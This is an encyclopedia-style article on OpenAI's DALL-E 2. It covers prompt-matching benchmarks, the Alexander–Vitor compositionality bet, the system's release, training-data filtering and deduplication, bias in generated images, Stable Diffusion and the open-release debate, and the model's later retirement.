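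Google's researchers created DrawBench, a set of prompts, to compare their own system, Imagen, with DALL-E 2, GLIDE and others. The prompts cover known weak points, including numbers, unusual colours, positions, rare words and written text. Human raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for image quality and for matching the prompt. This offers evidence about the text encoder, because Imagen encodes the caption with T5, a large language model trained only on text, and passes the output directly to its diffusion models, without a prior or a CLIP image embedding.

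That comparison can't isolate the effect of the text encoder, because the two systems also differ in their training data and much of their design. A test within Imagen is more informative. Google's researchers found that enlarging the text encoder improved the images more than enlarging the image model did. GLIDE's better performance on the cubes suggests a separate problem with the CLIP embedding, which GLIDE doesn't use. A weak text encoder and a lossy image embedding could easily both have contributed.

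### The bet on whether the failures would last

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into these failures to match the prompt while using DALL-E 2 to design stained-glass windows. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of them. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, arguing that the system lacked an internal model of the world. Vitor considered the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would take something close to general intelligence.

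Alexander argued for optimism in June 2022 in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had earlier published prompts that the language model GPT-2 failed. Alexander tried nine of them on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one grades. Alexander predicted that image generators would improve in the same way, with a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but "otherwise basically no different". Alexander concedes that Marcus could still be right that such systems lack some essential part of human intelligence, but argues that Marcus's examples don't demonstrate this if the next model gets them right.

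Alexander and Vitor agreed on five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

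On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get ten tries at each scene. Alexander would win if at least three scenes had an image that was correct in every detail. The stake was $100, according to the terms Alexander later quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that evaluated the images, says it was $3,000 but gives no source. Alexander's figure is more credible because he ends the same post by asking Vitor for the $100.

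DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in Alexander's bet. In September 2022, he claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won early because Imagen had succeeded on three. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so robots had replaced the humans in the prompts. Surge AI then asked ten of its workers to judge each image, and only the cat clearly passed. The workers split five to five on the best llama image, where the "bell" looked to some like a globe, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won on 8 October.

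Surge AI also had twenty workers compare Imagen's images with DALL-E 2's. They preferred Imagen on three of the prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, so Imagen's advantage was much less clear than in Google's DrawBench results.

DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next system, didn't win the bet either. In January 2024, Surge AI found that it passed two of the five prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were right, but only two of the farmer pictures were, and none of the raven, llama or astronaut pictures. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a model to win in 2023. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90%.

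Five prompts are a small sample, and DALL-E 3 did better in a broader test. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reused Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts, rewording 25 of them to get past OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 outperformed DALL-E 2 on every relation they compared. For "on", "near" and "in", participants judged that more than 80% of DALL-E 3's images matched the prompt on average, against less than 40% for DALL-E 2.

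But when Fu and colleagues reversed the roles, changing a tiger chasing a rabbit to a rabbit chasing a tiger, the results got significantly worse. The drop was large for "in", "on" and "chasing", and close to zero for "near" and "touching", where swapping the two objects doesn't change the meaning. Most prompts that combined two relations among three objects also did badly. DALL-E 3 had therefore improved a great deal but was still unreliable on unfamiliar arrangements. The researchers link this to how common a scene is in the training data, but their statistical support is thin, since the correlation between a prompt's likelihood and its success was only 0.09.

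The bet ended on schedule on 1 June 2025, when a reader of Alexander's blog ran the prompts through GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Alexander judged all five images correct on the first try. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed the win, accepting the ball as red given the picture's yellow tint. Vitor also conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

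So an image generator could produce scenes this complex, and Alexander was right about the timing. The evidence that scale alone was enough is weaker, because DALL-E 3 had still fallen short and GPT-4o is not an enlarged DALL-E 2. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into the language model, which produces pictures autoregressively, as the first DALL-E did. If anything, this fits Alexander's original guess that better language models would fix the problem.

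In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but disputed Alexander's claim that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are combined. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or a company could have trained on similar ones. Marcus also asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

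The contamination argument isn't very convincing here, because Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeds on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus himself had reported one such success, a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee that has a red basketball on top. Failures on harder prompts are a better argument, and Alexander had found one too. GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction heard once, and expects models to overcome it by drawing in stages and checking each stage against the prompt. Marcus thinks the limits are inherent in large language models, and predicts that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

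## Release, use and the image-generation boom of 2022

OpenAI took about six months to open DALL-E 2 to everyone. In February 2022, two months before the announcement, 23 outside researchers red-teamed the system, or searched it for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted people access at first, and OpenAI did so. Vox puts the first group at about 400 people, including OpenAI employees and board members, and says they could use the images only for non-commercial purposes. OpenAI (2022) counts 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, which probably excludes its staff.

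OpenAI had been less cautious with its language model GPT-3, which it gave to selected businesses for commercial use while knowing that the model was biased. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a limited release reveals problems that nobody can predict. He also said that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they saw competitors catching up.

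By 18 May, users had made over 3 million images, and OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or no more than about 1.5 violations per 10,000 images. The rate is low, but most of these users were hand-picked, OpenAI had asked users not to share photorealistic faces, and unflagged violations weren't counted.

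The system had passed 100,000 users by July, according to ETCentric's *Legal Questions Loom as OpenAI Widens Access to DALL-E*, which cites TechCrunch. On 20 July OpenAI started a paid beta and began inviting a million people from the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) sets out the terms. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four images, so an image made with bought credits cost about three cents. Users could now sell their images, including those made during the preview. OpenAI refused attempts to depict public figures, uploads containing realistic faces, and violent, adult or political content.

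OpenAI ended the waiting list on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022). By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). At that rate, users made as many images in a day and a half as they had in the first six weeks.

On 3 November, OpenAI released an API that let developers build DALL-E 2 into their own software. At the time, 3 million people were using the system and generating 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Microsoft was already adding it to its search engine Bing and to a new graphic design app.

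### Filtering the training data

OpenAI put some safeguards in place before DALL-E 2's release. To limit the model's ability to generate graphic violence and sexual content, the company trained classifiers to find such images and removed them from the training data.

OpenAI started each classifier with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. To correct false alarms, people then labelled images that the current classifier had marked for removal. To find what the classifier missed, the researchers trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which bad images those versions tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones. They set the final threshold to catch nearly all bad images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most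 of the removed images didn't break the content policy.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, its earlier diffusion model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

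The researchers suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Either would make the filters discard more pictures of women. As a quick check, they compared the captions before and after filtering, and found that the word "woman" appeared 14% less often and the word "man" 6% less often.

OpenAI illustrates its remedy for filtering bias with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats, two-thirds of the remaining images are cats, and a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Counting each dog image twice in the training loss restores the balance.

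Real datasets don't come neatly sorted into cats and dogs, so the researchers trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of both. Each image x in the filtered dataset then gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{filtered}\,|\,x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture has a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered set and gets a weight of 1.5. A cat picture gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split of the unfiltered data.

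The method only works if the classifier is fairly weak. Filtering increases every surviving image's share of the dataset by the same factor, so a classifier that had learned the filter exactly would give all of these images the same weight, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which detects broad categories but can't predict with certainty whether the filter would remove a particular image.

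With the weights applied, the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one up and one down. Fine-tuning the filtered model with the weights also made its images much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where the researchers had seen bias. The method was only meant to undo the bias that filtering had added, so even a perfect correction would leave a model that drew more male than female CEOs.

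### Copies of training images

OpenAI had also noticed that predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. To measure this, the company took 50,000 captions from the training data, generated an image for each, and ranked the results by their similarity to the original pictures. It then inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, less than 1% of the total.

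Nearly all of these images were simple vector graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the dataset might contain drawings of the same clock at one, two and three o'clock, so a model would train on almost the same picture repeatedly.

The solution was to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates. Comparing every pair in a dataset of hundreds of millions would take hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the researchers sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. In a trial on part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs but missed those split between clusters. Different random samples of the data give different cluster boundaries, so the researchers repeated the clustering five times and found 97% of the pairs.

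Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI tested whether this hurt the model, since pictures of the same clock at different times might help it learn to tell the time. Human raters compared two otherwise identical models, one trained with the duplicates and one without, and slightly preferred the one trained without them.

The researchers then repeated the search with the deduplicated model and found no copies among its 50,000 images, even when they compared each image with the whole training set. If the search would have caught every copy, this result implies that the true rate for such prompts is below about 0.006%, with 95% confidence. That is strong evidence against exact copying when someone enters a training caption once. It is little evidence about whether users could extract a particular picture by trying many times, and the search did not test for imitation of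 an artist's style.

OpenAI used these methods on DALL-E 2's data but ran its published tests on other models. It used GLIDE for the filtering experiment, first saw the copying in unnamed predecessors of DALL-E 2, and doesn't identify the models in the deduplication tests.

### Bias in the images people made

The images still showed bias once people began using the system. Vox reproduced examples for lawyers and flight attendants from the risk document OpenAI had published with the preview.

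In July 2022, shortly before the beta, OpenAI introduced a change for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It did not give the number of users, the method or the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

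The announcement said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Researchers soon noticed that DALL-E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a New Scientist article listed under Incident 179 in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI confirmed to The Verge in September that it was inserting such phrases. The technique therefore changed the prompts without changing the model's associations.

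Later measurements suggest that much bias remained. In *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), 2% of the people in DALL-E 2's portraits of various occupations were Black, compared with 12.6% of workers in the labour statistics. The share was 9% for Midjourney and 5% for Stable Diffusion, two rival systems. All three also underrepresented women, who made up 46.8% of the workforce, although the evidence for this was weaker for DALL-E 2. These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's figure, which measured whether users noticed diversity, not whether the proportions were right.

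Stereotypes can also persist in how generated images portray people. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) cites research by Bianchi and colleagues, who found that neither the guardrails in systems like DALL-E nor carefully worded prompts weakened associations between certain groups and things like poverty.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI revised both of its remedies. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to keep more pictures of women in the training data. It also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe more diverse people. The rewriting sometimes made mistakes, such as adding people to scenes that had none. Without the rewriting, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, so the direction of gender bias can depend on the system and the prompts.

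### The other systems of 2022

For much of 2022, people who wanted to try DALL-E 2 had to wait, and many used something else. Craiyon, a small open model based on the first DALL-E, was free for anyone to use. It was called DALL-E Mini until OpenAI asked for a new name in June. Its crude, funny pictures spread widely that summer. Google announced Imagen in May but didn't open it to the public at first. Midjourney, from an independent company of the same name, ran as an online service like DALL-E 2.

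Stable Diffusion changed the situation most because anyone could download it. The startup Stability AI released it on 22 August 2022 with its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An optimised version ran on an ordinary computer with a modest graphics card, so users no longer had to rely on a company's servers or follow the rules for using them.

Stable Diffusion could run on such hardware because it is small and removes noise from a VAE's compressed version of the picture instead of from the pixels, an approach known as latent diffusion. Its diffusion network has 860 million parameters and its text encoder 123 million, together less than a fifth of unCLIP's 5.5 billion. The text encoder comes from CLIP, but Stable Diffusion has no prior and doesn't generate a CLIP image embedding, so its design is closer to GLIDE's than to unCLIP's.

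### Did publishing DALL-E 2 enable the unrestricted copies?

Later in 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI shared responsibility for what people did with Stable Diffusion. They thought OpenAI's safeguards for DALL-E 2 had worked very well. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting it to produce particularly offensive content, and had read posts by users who tried to make pornography, failed and often lost their accounts.

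But those safeguards applied only to OpenAI's own service. The argument goes that by showing such a system was possible and describing much of how it worked, OpenAI made it easier for others to fund and build one without the same protections. Stability AI released a safety classifier with Stable Diffusion, but users could turn it off. It had also planned to give the weights only to approved applicants at first, but someone leaked them days before the release. People were soon making pornography with the model, and Reddit banned several forums devoted to it under its rules against non-consensual intimate images. New tools could adapt the model to depict a specific person using three to five photographs.

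Casper and colleagues accept that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but think a delay would still have been valuable because it would have given regulation and safety work time to catch up. They want developers to limit what a system can do and who can use it, and to publish an honest account of its costs and benefits, including those of foreseeable copies.

Part of this argument doesn't fit the chronology. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published the latent diffusion paper behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2, and the unCLIP paper cites it. The unCLIP paper therefore can't have supplied Stable Diffusion's basic design. Stable Diffusion doesn't use unCLIP's main idea either. It takes only CLIP's text encoder from OpenAI, which had released CLIP openly in January 2021. Casper and colleagues' term "copycat" is thus misleading as a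 description of the technology.

The claim that DALL-E 2 motivated Stable Diffusion has better support. Casper and colleagues report that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. The timing also allows for it, since DALL-E 2 had been public for four and a half months when Stable Diffusion came out, and training Stable Diffusion took roughly 24 days. The run used about 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 GPUs and cost $600,000.

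OpenAI had anticipated such an effect but did not change its plans because of it. Casper and colleagues complain that OpenAI's risk document barely mentioned copies, but Vox quotes a passage warning that the demonstration "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in related technologies.

Any estimate of how much later an open model would have appeared without DALL-E 2 is a guess. The published design, the low cost of training and Brundage's remark about rivals catching up suggest a short delay, perhaps months. A few months would have helped potential victims somewhat, but would probably have been too short to pass new laws.

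In the comments on Casper and colleagues' post, several readers defended open release or at least questioned the case against it. One compared image generators to film, which someone in the 1910s could have dismissed as mere entertainment with a dangerous use in propaganda. The same reader noted that the post didn't estimate how many people would be harmed, and argued that stopping people from sharing such models would intrude on the open internet. Another noted that society doesn't restrict cameras just because voyeurs use them, and suggested that generated pictures could make teaching materials clearer. A third argued that technologies with many uses are more dangerous but also more valuable, and that the law should punish people who make deepfake pornography instead of restricting the tools.

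Asked for numbers, one of the post's defenders cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. The figure is evidence that deepfakes were already a problem, but it predates these models and so doesn't measure how much they added. The defenders also argued that it is easiest to act before a technology spreads, since nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers. They have a point, and controlling release is compatible with punishing misuse.

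Open weights let outside researchers look inside Stable Diffusion and its descendants to trace the models' errors, which they couldn't do with DALL-E 2. This is a good reason to give researchers access to a model's weights, though it doesn't by itself require releasing them to everyone.

### Successors and retirement

OpenAI replaced DALL-E 2 as its leading image model in October 2023, when it added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. Users could describe a picture loosely, and the language model GPT-4 would write a more detailed prompt. DALL-E 2 remained available to developers through OpenAI's API.

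In March 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT to GPT-4o's image generator. The company later reported that over 130 million people had made more than 700 million images with it in the first week, or about 100 million a day. That was 25 times DALL-E 2's daily output in November 2022.

OpenAI told developers on 14 November 2025 that it would retire both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and removed them from the API on 12 May 2026. DALL-E 2 had lasted just over four years. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends three newer models as replacements, but also schedules two of them, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1-mini, for removal by 1 December 2026.

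OpenAI's image model as of late 2026 is Images 2.6, which it released on 4 November. The model can also make short animations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. That is more than 140 times the rate when the DALL-E 2 API opened.
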